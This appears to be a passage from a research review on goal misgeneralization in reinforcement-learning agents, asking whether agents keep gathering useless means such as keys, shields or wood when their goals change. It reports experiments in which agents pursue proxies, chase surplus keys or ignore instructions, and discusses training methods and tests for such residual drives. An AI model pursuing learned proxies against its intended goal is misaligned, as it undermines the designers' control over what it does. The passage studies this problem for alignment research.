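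| Stored state values that are out of date | Takes the key | Takes it |
| Planning without a drive | Leaves the key | Leaves it |
| Planning with a drive | Takes the key | Takes it |

Balleine and colleagues' second experiment suggests a way to distinguish an outdated state value from a drive. They let rats taste the devalued sugar water without performing the actions that had earned it. Similarly, an experimenter could turn learning on for a while and start each episode with the agent already holding a key, under goals that make the key useless. The agent would learn that having a key leads to no reward, but would get no practice in fetching keys or leaving them alone. Once learning is turned off again, an agent guided by state values should stop pressing the button, while an agent with a drive should still press it.

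While the network is fixed, an outdated state value can matter as much as a drive, since both can lead the agent to gather keys under goals that keys do not serve. The difference affects how to correct the agent. Experience of useless keys should remove a mistaken expectation, but it may not change an agent that values keys for themselves, because that agent is not wrong about what having a key leads to.

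### Two experiments on useless gathering in people

People sometimes pursue options and rewards that they cannot use, even in games they have never played. Shin and Ariely gave 157 people 100 clicks each to use in a computer game with three rooms. A click inside any room paid 3 cents on average, while moving to another room used a click and paid nothing. In one version, the doors to unused rooms shrank, and a door disappeared if the player made 15 clicks without returning to it.

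Players changed rooms 16.7 times on average when doors could disappear and 7.5 times when they could not. They earned 14 percent less in the first case and 8 percent less in the second than they would have by staying in one room. Since they did not know what the rooms paid, some of this movement could have been sensible exploration.

In a second experiment with 105 people, Shin and Ariely told some players that all three rooms paid the same on average and let others practice first. Players with either kind of information moved less overall, but the threat of losing a door still made them move more, and the information did not significantly change the size of this effect. The groups were small, and a player might still have preferred a room with less variable payments, so the experiment does not rule out every good reason for moving.

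Players probably did not learn the habit in the game, because the effect appeared without long practice. They may have applied a general rule from everyday life, where losing an option can be harmful. Shin and Ariely suggest, based on their last experiment, that players disliked losing options more than they valued flexibility. An agent could show the same distinction if it paid to keep a door from locking but not to open an additional one.

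Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested whether people earn more than they can use. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), participants listened to pleasant music and could interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They could then eat as many as they liked, but they knew from the start that they could not take leftovers home. Those who needed 20 noises per chocolate earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. Those who needed 120 noises earned 2.5.

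They may have misjudged their appetites, but a second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Participants earned jokes and then saw them all within three minutes, so earning too many left no time to enjoy them. The best number was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier.

If participants had valued extra jokes for their own sake, asking what they wanted would probably not have had such a large effect. Hsee calls their behavior mindless accumulation, which is closer to a failure to check the goal than to a drive. Before letting a language model act, an experimenter could ask it how many keys its goal requires. If the model answers correctly and then stops gathering extra keys, it had the necessary knowledge but was not using it. The question might also work as a hint not to take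 extra keys, so a useful control is to ask about an unrelated object.

### Comparing value estimates

An experimenter with access to the network can look for signs of a drive without waiting for the agent to act. Many agents train with a second network, or a second output of the same network, called the *critic*. It estimates V(s,g), and training uses its estimates to improve the policy. The experimenter can give the critic the same situation twice, once with the key in the agent's possession and once without it, and compute

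ΔV(g) = V(s with key, g) − V(s without key, g)

Under a goal that needs the key, ΔV(g) should be positive. For example, if the critic's estimates are 0.70 with the key and 0.10 without it, ΔV(g) is 0.60. Under a held-out goal with the object in the hall, the key doesn't change the return the agent can still get, so both estimates should be the same, say 0.85. If the critic's estimate with the key is 0.93 instead, ΔV(g) is 0.08. A positive difference under many such goals would mean that the critic has learned to associate keys with reward whatever the goal.

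This association might only reflect progress through the episode. If the agent usually held a key near the end of successful training episodes, holding one predicts that reward is close. Comparing the key with a neutral object that the agent also tended to hold late in successful episodes, but that never helped, would show how much of the association comes from timing.

A high estimate also doesn't show that the agent will fetch the key. The critic predicts return, while the policy chooses the actions, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two can learn different objectives. Value estimates are more informative for agents that choose actions directly from stored action values, because the experimenter can compare Q for going toward the key with Q for going toward the goal, and the agent acts on the higher of the two.

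Even then, the estimate alone is not enough to tell a mistaken expectation from a drive, because a trained value combines everything the agent has learned to expect. It is most useful alongside behavior. If the agent keeps fetching useless keys after it has had experience with them and ΔV(g) has fallen to zero, an outdated state value is no longer a good explanation.

### Looking for goals inside a Craftax agent

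Researchers have tried to locate goals inside an agent that plays the survival game Craftax, with mixed results. They trained a network of about 5 million parameters for a billion steps, without conditioning it on a goal. It received the game's usual rewards for achievements, which require gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters.

They first trained *linear probes*, simple models that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted with high accuracy which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing. But probes given only the agent's observations did just as well, because the surroundings and the agent's inventory often made the next useful action obvious. Adding the directions found by the probes to the network's activity did not make the agent pursue other goals.

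A probe that finds "get the key" inside an agent therefore needs the same comparison with raw observations. Decoding a maze from a language model's activity has a related limit, because it can show what the model represents about the maze without showing the model's goal there.

Changing the network's weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and then transferred changed weights from the copies into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the copy on the new task.

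The researchers did not find a common set of weights that they could direct toward any goal. Different goals involved different weights, and the agent seemed to respond to immediate situations without planning far ahead. They interpret this as evidence of goal-specific reflexes that they could partly redirect, though they consider the results on the weights inconclusive. The transfers show how little has to change to make an agent hunt cows, but not that the original agent already had a drive to hunt them.

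The same method could help test for a residual drive. An experimenter could train a copy of an agent to leave keys alone under one goal that does not need them, then transfer a small set of the changed weights into the original. If the original then stopped taking useless keys under many other goals, on both familiar and new routes, but still fetched keys when it needed them, those weights would be a plausible location for a shared drive. If it stopped only on the familiar route, the transfer would more likely have altered a habit.

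## Agents trained on a single goal that gather more than they need

Early experiments on useless gathering, from 2021 and 2022, used agents with only one goal. The experimenters kept that goal but gave the world more of a resource than the agents could use, and the agents gathered more than they needed. Later work explains when training leaves this behavior in place and how to remove it, but none of these experiments tested whether it would continue under a different goal.

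### Keys and Chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a maze game called Keys and Chests, following an idea Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent picks up a key by walking into it, and opens a chest the same way if it is holding a key. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns no reward.

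The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and the agent never had enough keys. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The task was still to open chests, but the agent could now stop gathering keys much sooner.

The agent usually went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though this earned no extra reward and delayed its reward. Occasionally it left chests unopened to chase the pictures of keys on the screen.

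Langosco and colleagues say the agent collects as many keys as it can and sometimes visits chests. They suggest that it learned this partly because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest, and in training the two went together. The agent also had little reason to hurry in training, because with a discount factor of 0.999, delaying a chest by 20 steps lowers the chest's discounted reward by only about 2 percent. An agent that always gathered every key first would have lost little in mazes where it needed them all anyway.

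A reader of the first report of the experiment, by jbkjr and Langosco, suggested that the agent might instead be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests, which would be a fixed order of work with no special attraction to keys. An experimenter could test this by moving the surplus keys farther and farther away. An agent that follows a fixed order should fetch them at any distance, while an agent with a drive of limited strength should eventually leave them and open the chests.

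The published results do not settle this, because they do not include a count of surplus keys or a measure of how far the agent went to get them. The agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. But the best possible return may differ between the two kinds of maze, so this gap does not measure the agent's regret.

### A critic and a policy with different goals

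Langosco and colleagues also examined whether an agent's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned the same goal as its policy. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

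The researchers collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game. A visible coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, so the critic had apparently learned to value the wall there.

They then let the agent pass through the wall. A policy that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward had always come from the coin.

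The researchers did not make this comparison in Keys and Chests, so it is unclear whether the critic overvalued keys. Even if the critic assigned no value to useless keys, the policy could still collect them.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

In Monster Gridworld, a game from Shah and colleagues, shields become useless once the agent has used them to destroy all the monsters. The game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for running into a monster, unless it holds a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Monsters sometimes move two squares in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. The best policy concentrates on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterward.

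The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200 steps. Monsters were present for almost all of a 25-step episode, so agents trained on these episodes had little experience of being without them. In the test, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when they could have collected more apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 and stopped seeking shields once the monsters were gone.

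Training correctly gave the short-episode agents points for apples and none for picking up a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in a 25-step episode, so training did little to correct that preference. The short-episode agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, though they still collected some apples.

Sensible hedging could explain part of this. The agents' view of the whole grid showed that no monsters were left, but they had little evidence about whether monsters might return. This could justify keeping a few spare shields. It would be a poor reason to hold more than five of the ten they could carry, since the game starts with only five monsters.

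There is fairly good evidence that the behavior is consistent. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and tested each of the other eight for 100 episodes. Dropping the extremes makes the averages steadier but removes the runs that show how much the outcome can vary.

In another of their games, over-gathering reduced the agent's later reward during training, and the agent eventually stopped. It earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees appeared more often when more trees were standing. The game's formula gives a 30 percent chance of a new tree with ten trees left, about 9 percent with one left, and one in a million with none. The agent kept learning throughout. As it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave enough standing. Trees were the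 source of reward and not a means to it, so this was not a residual drive. But it shows what can happen when an agent cannot avoid experiencing the bad consequences of over-gathering, which the short-episode agents in Monster Gridworld hardly experienced.

### Questions with known answers

Shah and colleagues also found that Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, gathered needless information in their arithmetic test. The prompt allowed for "zero or more unknown variables", but all ten worked examples had exactly two. The researchers tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number.

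Gopher asked suitable questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 9 − 8, it still asked what 8 was, and answered correctly after the user told it. The researchers describe its apparent goal as asking at least one question before answering.

That is narrower than a drive for information, because a model that sought information for its own sake would have had as much reason to ask about the 9. The prompt set no cost for questions, so this condition made gathering information useless but not costly. A simpler explanation is that the model copied the pattern of the examples, and the researchers did not vary the examples to test this.

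These results are dated, since Gopher is far behind current language models and the game-playing agents were small networks. Shah and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce such failures, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the failures are.

### Why training can leave over-gathering in place

Training corrects a behavior only if it lowers the return by enough and often enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this precise for a true goal, such as opening chests, and a proxy goal, such as collecting keys as well. They sort situations into two kinds:

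- A situation is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training there can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy.
- A situation is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C.

A situation can be neither, if pursuing the proxy does some harm but never more than C.

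Let α be the share of C-distinguishing situations in training and β their larger share after training, when people use the agent. All other situations are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

1. comes within ε of the best average return in training,
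2. is optimal for the proxy goal after training, and
3. then falls short of the best average return under the true goal by more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy everywhere, and in each distinguishing situation it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing in the other situations. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training, and the policy can lose at most 1 in each, so its average loss during training is at most α. After training, it loses more than C in a share β of situations.

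Suppose 1 percent of training mazes punish over-gathering, each by 0.5. An agent that over-gathers in every maze has an average loss of

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best, this agent is good enough. If people then use it only in mazes where over-gathering lowers the return, its average loss rises to 0.5, a hundred times its loss in training.

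| Share of training mazes that punish over-gathering by 0.5 | Average loss in training | Within 0.01 of the best return? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.01 | Only just |
| 10% | 0.05 | No |

The theorem allows for losses as large as 1, so it guarantees such a policy only when picking up a surplus key causes a loss in at most 1 percent of mazes. With a loss of 0.5 per maze, over-gathering can persist up to 2 percent. Mazes where picking up a surplus key loses nothing don't count toward either limit, however many there are.

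Theorem 1 shows that an over-gathering policy can pass, but training won't necessarily produce one. Which passing policy an agent learns depends on what its network learns most easily.

### Training on the worst case

The over-gatherer passes because its few large losses barely raise the average. *Minimax expected regret* scores each policy by its regret on the mix of situations where that regret is highest, and selects the policy with the lowest score. In training, a program called the adversary searches for situations in which the current policy has high regret, and the agent then practices on them. Against the over-gatherer, the adversary would choose only the 1 percent of mazes where over-gathering causes a loss. The average loss would rise from 0.005 to 0.5, and the agent would no longer pass.

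Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best average true return after training, whatever mix of situations it meets. The theorem assumes that the policy can observe which situation it is in, so some policy is optimal in every situation, with zero regret. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in its worst mix, and no more than that in any other. If ε is 0.01, an agent could over-gather at most 2 percent of the time in a maze where doing so lowers the return by 0.5.

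The guarantee also requires that the adversary can produce the situations that matter and that the reward is correct in them. If the agent can't observe everything relevant, there may be no policy that is best in every situation, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

The adversary also has to select for high regret, not just low returns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized the agent's return in a game where a mouse looks for cheese. Usually, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the mazes this adversary selected, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could do better there, so an adversary that maximizes regret does not favor it.

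### Keys and Chests with different training methods

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these approaches in their own version of Keys and Chests, where ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests and surplus-key mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. The episode ended after 128 steps, or as soon as the agent had opened as many chests as the keys allowed. Opening the third chest in a surplus-key maze therefore ended the episode, so an agent that valued keys for themselves would have had a reason to delay opening it.

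The researchers varied the share of surplus-key mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with none and with nothing else. They used three methods:

- *Domain randomization* draws new mazes from a fixed mix and approximates training for the best average return.
- *Prioritized level replay* saves the mazes in which the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on them again.
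- *ACCEL* also replays such mazes and makes changes to them, for instance by moving a wall or a key.

Replay and ACCEL need a value for the best possible return in each maze. In one version, they used the highest return the agent had achieved there. In another, a program computed the true optimum by checking 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect keys and open chests.

| Training method | Estimate of the best return | Result in Keys and Chests |
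|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None needed | Over-gathered until about 10% of training mazes had surplus keys |
| Prioritized level replay | Best return seen | Did not select surplus-key mazes more often than the fixed mix |
| Prioritized level replay | Computed optimum | Selected surplus-key mazes more often than the fixed mix |
| ACCEL | Best return seen | Did worse than domain randomization |
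| ACCEL | Computed optimum | Largely avoided over-gathering at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000 |

The regret estimates explain why ACCEL could do both best and worst. Suppose a surplus-key maze has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. Ignoring the discount, its best return so far is 1. If it opens one chest again, its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more. The adversary then discards the maze from which the agent had most to learn. In mazes with ten chests, the agent is more likely to get a high return by chance, so the estimates are less misleading. ACCEL also makes variations of the mazes it saves, which seems to have made the problem worse because it was saving the wrong ones.

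Replay could not help when training included no surplus-key mazes to replay. A variant of ACCEL could create such mazes itself, since its edits could make either keys or chests the scarce object, and it brought them into training with both kinds of estimate. But the designers had given it an edit that changed exactly the relevant feature, and a designer who did not suspect over-gathering might not think to include one.

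### How the training mix affects the result

Training can need a much smaller share of corrective situations than the 10 percent in Keys and Chests. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

One reason for such differences is how noticeable the proxy is. In a game where cheese usually sat on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input. When they included it only once, agents were fairly good at pursuing the cheese even if training rarely separated it from the dish. Showing keys in the maze and again in the agent's inventory might also make them easier to learn about, although the researchers didn't test this.

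Longer training also helps, as Theorem 1 would suggest, because it brings the policy closer to the best average return. In the dish game, agents trained with the cheese and dish in different places in 0.1 percent of mazes gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When that percentage was lower, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match the results of most adversarial methods after 200 million.

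The kind of corrective situation matters as well as how many there are. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins throughout the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the training mazes placed cheese over quite a large area. An agent trained on mazes with one surplus key might therefore still over-gather in a maze with seven.

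Agents trained only on mazes with surplus keys did badly in mazes where keys were scarce, so an agent needs experience of both. The order of training may also matter. In a later study of 108 agents trained on one or two goals in sequence, Brown and Young found that values learned early can persist through later training.

The original Keys and Chests agent had trained only in mazes where keys were scarce, and the short-episode agents in Monster Gridworld had rarely seen a grid without monsters. Their results therefore show only that over-gathering can persist when almost nothing in training discourages it.

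### The controls in each study

All four experiments included some evidence that the agent or model was still competent, but they differ in how well they exclude other explanations.

| Experiment | Evidence of competence | Comparisons | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues | Gathered keys and opened chests in the test mazes | Return in training mazes | No count of surplus keys, neutral object or range of costs |
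| Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues | Continued to collect apples and shields | A random agent, and agents trained on longer episodes | No neutral object or range of costs |
| Arithmetic, Shah and colleagues | Asked suitable questions with one or three unknowns | Different numbers of unknowns | No examples without unknowns, and no cost for asking |
| Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | High return in ordinary mazes | Computed optimum, and agents trained only on surplus-key mazes | No neutral object or new way to obtain keys |

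Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the most complete controls. They trained some agents only on surplus-key mazes, which showed what return was achievable there and makes it unlikely that the extra keys had a hidden use. They also recorded the average number of keys each agent held. An agent tended to hold more keys where its return was low, so it was not simply getting lost. Holding more than three keys is clearly excessive in a maze with three chests.

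Agents in this game pick up every key they walk over, so they may still have collected some of those keys by accident. A random agent, like the one in Monster Gridworld, would have shown how many accidental pickups to expect.

None of the experiments rules out habit. Keys lay in different places in every maze, so the agents are unlikely to have been repeating a memorized route, but they could have been following a reflex to approach any key in view.

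### Why one goal is not enough

Even with every control in place, these experiments could not have shown a leftover drive, because the goal never changed. The agents still had to open chests, collect apples while avoiding monsters, or give the value of an expression.

Two goal-conditioned agents could both gather surplus keys when the goal is to open chests but differ when the goal is to reach a flag, with one ignoring the keys and the other still collecting them. Only the second agent has a tendency to gather keys that holds across both goals, but the two would behave identically in Keys and Chests.

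More mazes or training runs would give a better estimate of the drive's strength, d, when the goal is to open chests, but no information about d when the goal is to reach the flag.

The agents in the original experiments could not have taken the second test, because their networks had no input for a goal. They learned a single way of responding to a game in which keys were valuable because they opened chests. They could have gathered too many keys because they were mistaken about how to open chests, for example by overestimating how many keys they needed. Such a mistake might not affect an agent trying to reach a flag.

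If an agent gathers too much only when its goal is to open chests, people can correct the behavior by adding mazes with surplus keys to its training for that goal, or by giving it another goal. A residual drive would remain after the goal changed.

Passing a surplus test does not rule out a leftover drive either. An agent trained on a good mix of mazes might learn to collect one key for each chest it sees and then stop. It would do well in Keys and Chests with any number of surplus keys. But if its goal were instead to reach a flag in a maze with three worthless chests, it might still collect three keys on the way.

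## Agents given goals that differ from their training goals

Some trained agents can receive a new goal at test time, unlike the agents that gathered surplus keys and shields. Borsa and colleagues, who devised the Trip MDP, trained agents to collect objects in a 3D room and then gave them goals that penalized collecting some of those objects.

### Objects that now lose points

The room contains TVs, balls, hats and balloons, and a goal is a reward vector with one entry for each type of object. The agents trained on only four goals, each of which gave 1 point for one type and nothing for the others. The new goals included [1, −1, 0, 0], which gives a point for a TV and subtracts one for a ball. The agents had never received a negative reward before. After every 20 million frames of training, the researchers froze the networks and recorded the average reward over 20 one-minute episodes for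 each new goal.

They compared two kinds of agent. Standard agents feed the four rewards into the network, which estimates the return of each action. The others use *successor features*, a relative of the successor representation. Their network predicts how many objects of each type the agent will collect, and the agent multiplies these numbers by the rewards afterwards:

Q(s,a) = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + w₃ψ₃ + w₄ψ₄

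Here w₁ is the reward for a TV, and ψ₁ is the number of TVs the agent expects to collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows some policy, with later TVs counting for less. Suppose going left leads to 5 TVs and 1 ball, and going right leads to 6 TVs and 4 balls. If each TV is worth 1 point and balls are worth nothing, going right is better, 6 to 5. If each ball is worth −1 instead, the values become 4 for left and 2 for right, so the agent goes left. It can do this without any experience of penalties, because they enter only when the expected counts are multiplied by the rewards.

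The predictions also depend on which policy the agent expects to follow. The agent can consider the four policies it learned for the training goals, a policy the network generates for the new goal, or all five. It then takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies it considers.

| Agent | Result on new goals |
|---|---|
| Standard network | Generalized quite well, but clearly worse than the agents with successor features |
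| Successor features, policy for the new goal only | Considerably better than the standard network |
| Successor features, four training policies | Better again, and often the best when goals included penalties |
| Successor features, all five policies | Better than the new policy alone, but sometimes worse than the training policies alone, especially with penalties |

A fifth policy sometimes hurt performance, probably because the network's predictions for it were inaccurate. When Borsa and colleagues trained the network on a wider range of policies, the policy for the new goal by itself did almost as well as the training policies.

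The agents could have earned high rewards while still collecting penalized objects. Under [1, −1, 0, 0], an agent that collects ten TVs and four balls scores 6 points, the same as one that collects six TVs and no balls. Goals with only penalties are more informative because every lost point comes from picking up a penalized object. But some of those pickups could be accidents, and the room had no neutral object for comparison because each of the four types had been a goal in training.

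In training, a ball was also worth collecting because the goal rewarded it, not because it helped the agent get another object, such as a TV. An agent that kept collecting balls would be showing the influence of an old goal rather than a drive toward something that had only been useful as a means.

Agents that reuse their training policies could have another problem in a test with keys. Suppose every training goal required a key, so that all the stored policies fetch one. When the agent considers a step toward an object in the hall, it can only predict what happens if it then follows one of these policies and fetches the key anyway. It may therefore fetch the key despite a penalty that it has counted correctly. The opposite error occurs in the Trip MDP, where an agent that knows only the best policies for coffee alone and food alone never researches the city, even when its tastes make research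 worthwhile.

In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) tested the method on new costs instead of new objects. Their agent crossed a small grid where every step lost some reward and moves sometimes slipped sideways. They trained it on two step costs and two slip rates, then tested it on 620 combinations within the same range. It chose the best action in 86.7 percent of states on average. A version that also received the slip rate reached 93.6 percent, so some of the errors came from misjudging the slip rate rather than the cost. Another version had the least accurate value estimates of the four they tested but the second most accurate actions, at 91.3 percent, so an agent can estimate values poorly and still choose the best action.

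### Old goals that survive retraining

To see how earlier goals affect later behavior, Brown and Young first trained 12 agents to reach a single object in a maze, one agent for each combination of three colors and four shapes. Each agent earned 1 point for reaching its object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

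For the test, the researchers added a new color and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They placed each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Agents ignored most objects, but one score per object predicted their choices among the rest well. The prediction applies σ, the function used in the formula for taking a key, to the difference between the two objects' scores.

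The accuracy was 89.73 percent across almost 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs, and near-ties were left out. Training did not require this consistency between objects that an agent had never seen together, so the result is encouraging for attempts to measure a drive.

Agents trained on one goal and then another kept values from the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. Across all the agents trained on two goals, a color or shape that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in agents trained on a different color or shape instead.

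Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of contributions from its color and shape. Training on an object with features φ raises its value v(φ) to a ceiling of 1/τ, where τ is a constant fitted to the data. Any other object, with features φ′, changes in value by

(1/τ − v(φ)) × φ′ᵀMφ / φᵀMφ

The first factor is how far the training object was below the ceiling. The second is how similarly the network treats the two objects, using the same matrix M as before. With the published values, the ceiling is about 1.43, and training each stage to completion gives these results:

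| Training | Value of blue diamond | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.57 | −1.38 |
| Blue diamond | 1.43 | −1.74 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| Red cross only | −1.80 | 1.43 |

The second stage lowers the value of the blue diamond only from 1.43 to 1.17. The network represents the two objects as nearly unrelated, and no blue diamonds appear in the second stage, so nothing teaches the agent to ignore them. According to the model, the two-stage agent would go to a blue diamond about 76 percent of the time when alone with it in a maze, compared with about 14 percent for the agent trained only on the red cross.

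The model also explains why a second goal sometimes has less effect than expected. After training on a red diamond, an agent already values red, so its value for a red cross starts at about −0.04 instead of −1.74. That value has less than half as far to rise, so crosses gain correspondingly less value. In the experiments, too, when both goals were red, the agent's value for red grew stronger and its value for crosses stayed much weaker than in an agent trained only on the red cross.

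A version of the model that used only the latest goal fitted worse, with an average error of 0.204 compared with 0.151 for the full model. Random guessing gave 0.368. A version that used both goals but ignored their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Which goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more to the fit than their order. The full model also predicted two-stage agents well when the researchers fitted it only to one-stage agents.

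These results make it more plausible that a network could keep valuing keys after they stop being useful, especially if it has trained on later goals in places without keys. But these agents had no goal input to indicate that the blue diamond was no longer wanted. A goal-conditioned agent has that information and may use it. The diamond had also been a source of reward itself, whereas a key only helps an agent reach a source of reward. Each sequence of goals produced just one agent, although patterns that recur across many sequences are unlikely to depend on a single unusual run.

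The experiment did not measure what an agent would give up for its old target either. The mazes placed objects at random distances, so researchers could use the same kind of data to estimate the most extra steps an agent will take to reach a blue diamond before it chooses a nearer object instead.

### Goals that contain "not"

An experimenter could tell an agent to reach the exit but not take the key. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) shows why a trained agent may do the opposite. The agent stood in a simulated room with two objects and received instructions such as "find a box" or "find a not box", which meant to find the other object. The researchers trained it on positive instructions for every object but on negative instructions for only some, then tested it on negative instructions for the rest.

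| Objects used to teach "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

An agent guessing between two objects would be right 50 percent of the time. The agent that learned "not" from six objects did worse than this, usually going to the object it should have avoided, even though it had followed its training instructions perfectly. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a label for the other objects in its small training set. Training with 100 objects helped a lot, but the agent still failed about one time in five.

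The same kind of agent did well on other new instructions. After learning to find a set of objects and lift some of them, it could lift the rest with near-perfect accuracy. Success with new combinations of verbs and objects is therefore weak evidence that an agent will understand a prohibition. If an agent takes the key after being told not to, the experimenter can try the same instruction with a neutral object. If the agent takes whatever the instruction names, it is misreading "not".

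The type of environment also affects how well agents handle new objects. In a task of putting objects on a bed, agents reached 63 percent accuracy on new objects in the 3D room but only 40 percent in a grid world seen from above. When Hill and colleagues gave the grid agent a smaller view centered on itself, its accuracy rose to 60 percent. Agents in grid-world tests of residual drives may therefore need this kind of view to understand held-out goals.

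*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D worlds, where each goal combines conditions such as being near a pyramid, holding a sphere or not holding one. With about 200 conditions, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals. An experimenter could reward an agent for being near a yellow pyramid while not holding a purple sphere, so the agent would earn nothing while it held the sphere.

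XLand also allows goals that are always met, such as "see a purple sphere or do not see one". Every policy is optimal for such a goal, so gathering resources neither helps nor hurts the agent's score. XLand agents are promising test subjects because they showed broad ability on held-out games, with few catastrophic failures. However, a score for meeting the goal does not measure what else an agent gathered while pursuing it.

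### Wood in Minecraft

Wood is useful for many different goals in the game *Minecraft* because players need it for every tool (*MineRL*, 2019). An agent that learned from human players might therefore gather wood even when its instructions don't call for it. Published evidence shows that such agents often fall back on their usual behavior, but not that they gather wood whatever their instructions.

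*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned by imitating people in online videos. The agent collected significantly more oak logs when told that it was going to chop wood than under other instructions, but instructions to craft particular items had no significant effect on what it crafted.

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, trained a version of this agent to follow instructions more closely. They found that it still often ignored them and acted as it would have without any. To correct this, they had the network score each possible action twice, once with the instruction and once without, and combined the scores:

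final score = (1 + λ) × score with instruction − λ × score without

Suppose the agent can chop a tree or dig. Without an instruction, chopping scores 2 points more than digging, so the agent chops 88 percent of the time. Telling it to dig reduces the lead to 1 point, but it still chops 73 percent of the time. With λ = 5, the lead becomes 6 × 1 − 5 × 2 = −4, and the agent chops only 2 percent of the time. In the experiments, the agent collected 15 times as much wood on request with this correction as without it.

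When told to collect wood, the agent with the correction collected 4.9 times as much as the original agent did without instructions. When its instructions had nothing to do with wood, it pursued wood less than the original agent did, which is the opposite of gathering wood regardless of the goal. However, it broke wood more than leaves when it was supposed to break leaves. This result points the other way, but trees have both wood and leaves.

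The agent sometimes gathered wood for an apparent purpose. When shown a video of a tower being built, it sometimes collected logs and then built a small tower. Lifshitz and colleagues attribute this to the video, in which the tower was made of logs.

These results come close to testing whether an agent keeps pursuing a useful means under unrelated instructions, but they leave three problems. The correction subtracts the agent's default behavior, so it could hide a tendency to gather wood that remains in the network. A test should therefore include λ = 0, which removes the correction. An agent that gathers less wood than an uninstructed one may also still be gathering some of it on purpose, and each instruction had only ten episodes. Finally, these instruction-following agents learned largely by imitation, so one that gathered needless wood might be copying players who needed it. That would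 be little evidence about whether rewards can turn a means into a drive.

*CrafterDojo* (2025) includes a test that would be useful for a follow-up in Crafter, a simpler game with similar resources. The agent gets the materials for an item and ten steps to make it. For example, an agent told to make a stone sword starts with three wood and one stone. The test also runs a version of the agent that receives no instructions, for comparison. It is meant to measure instruction following, but an experimenter could also count how much wood the agent collects when it already has enough. Needless gathering could leave the agent with too few steps to make the sword.

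### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train a goal-conditioned agent on goals for which some means is useful, then give it held-out goals for which that means is useless or costly, and measure how often the agent still obtains it. Several studies include parts of this test.

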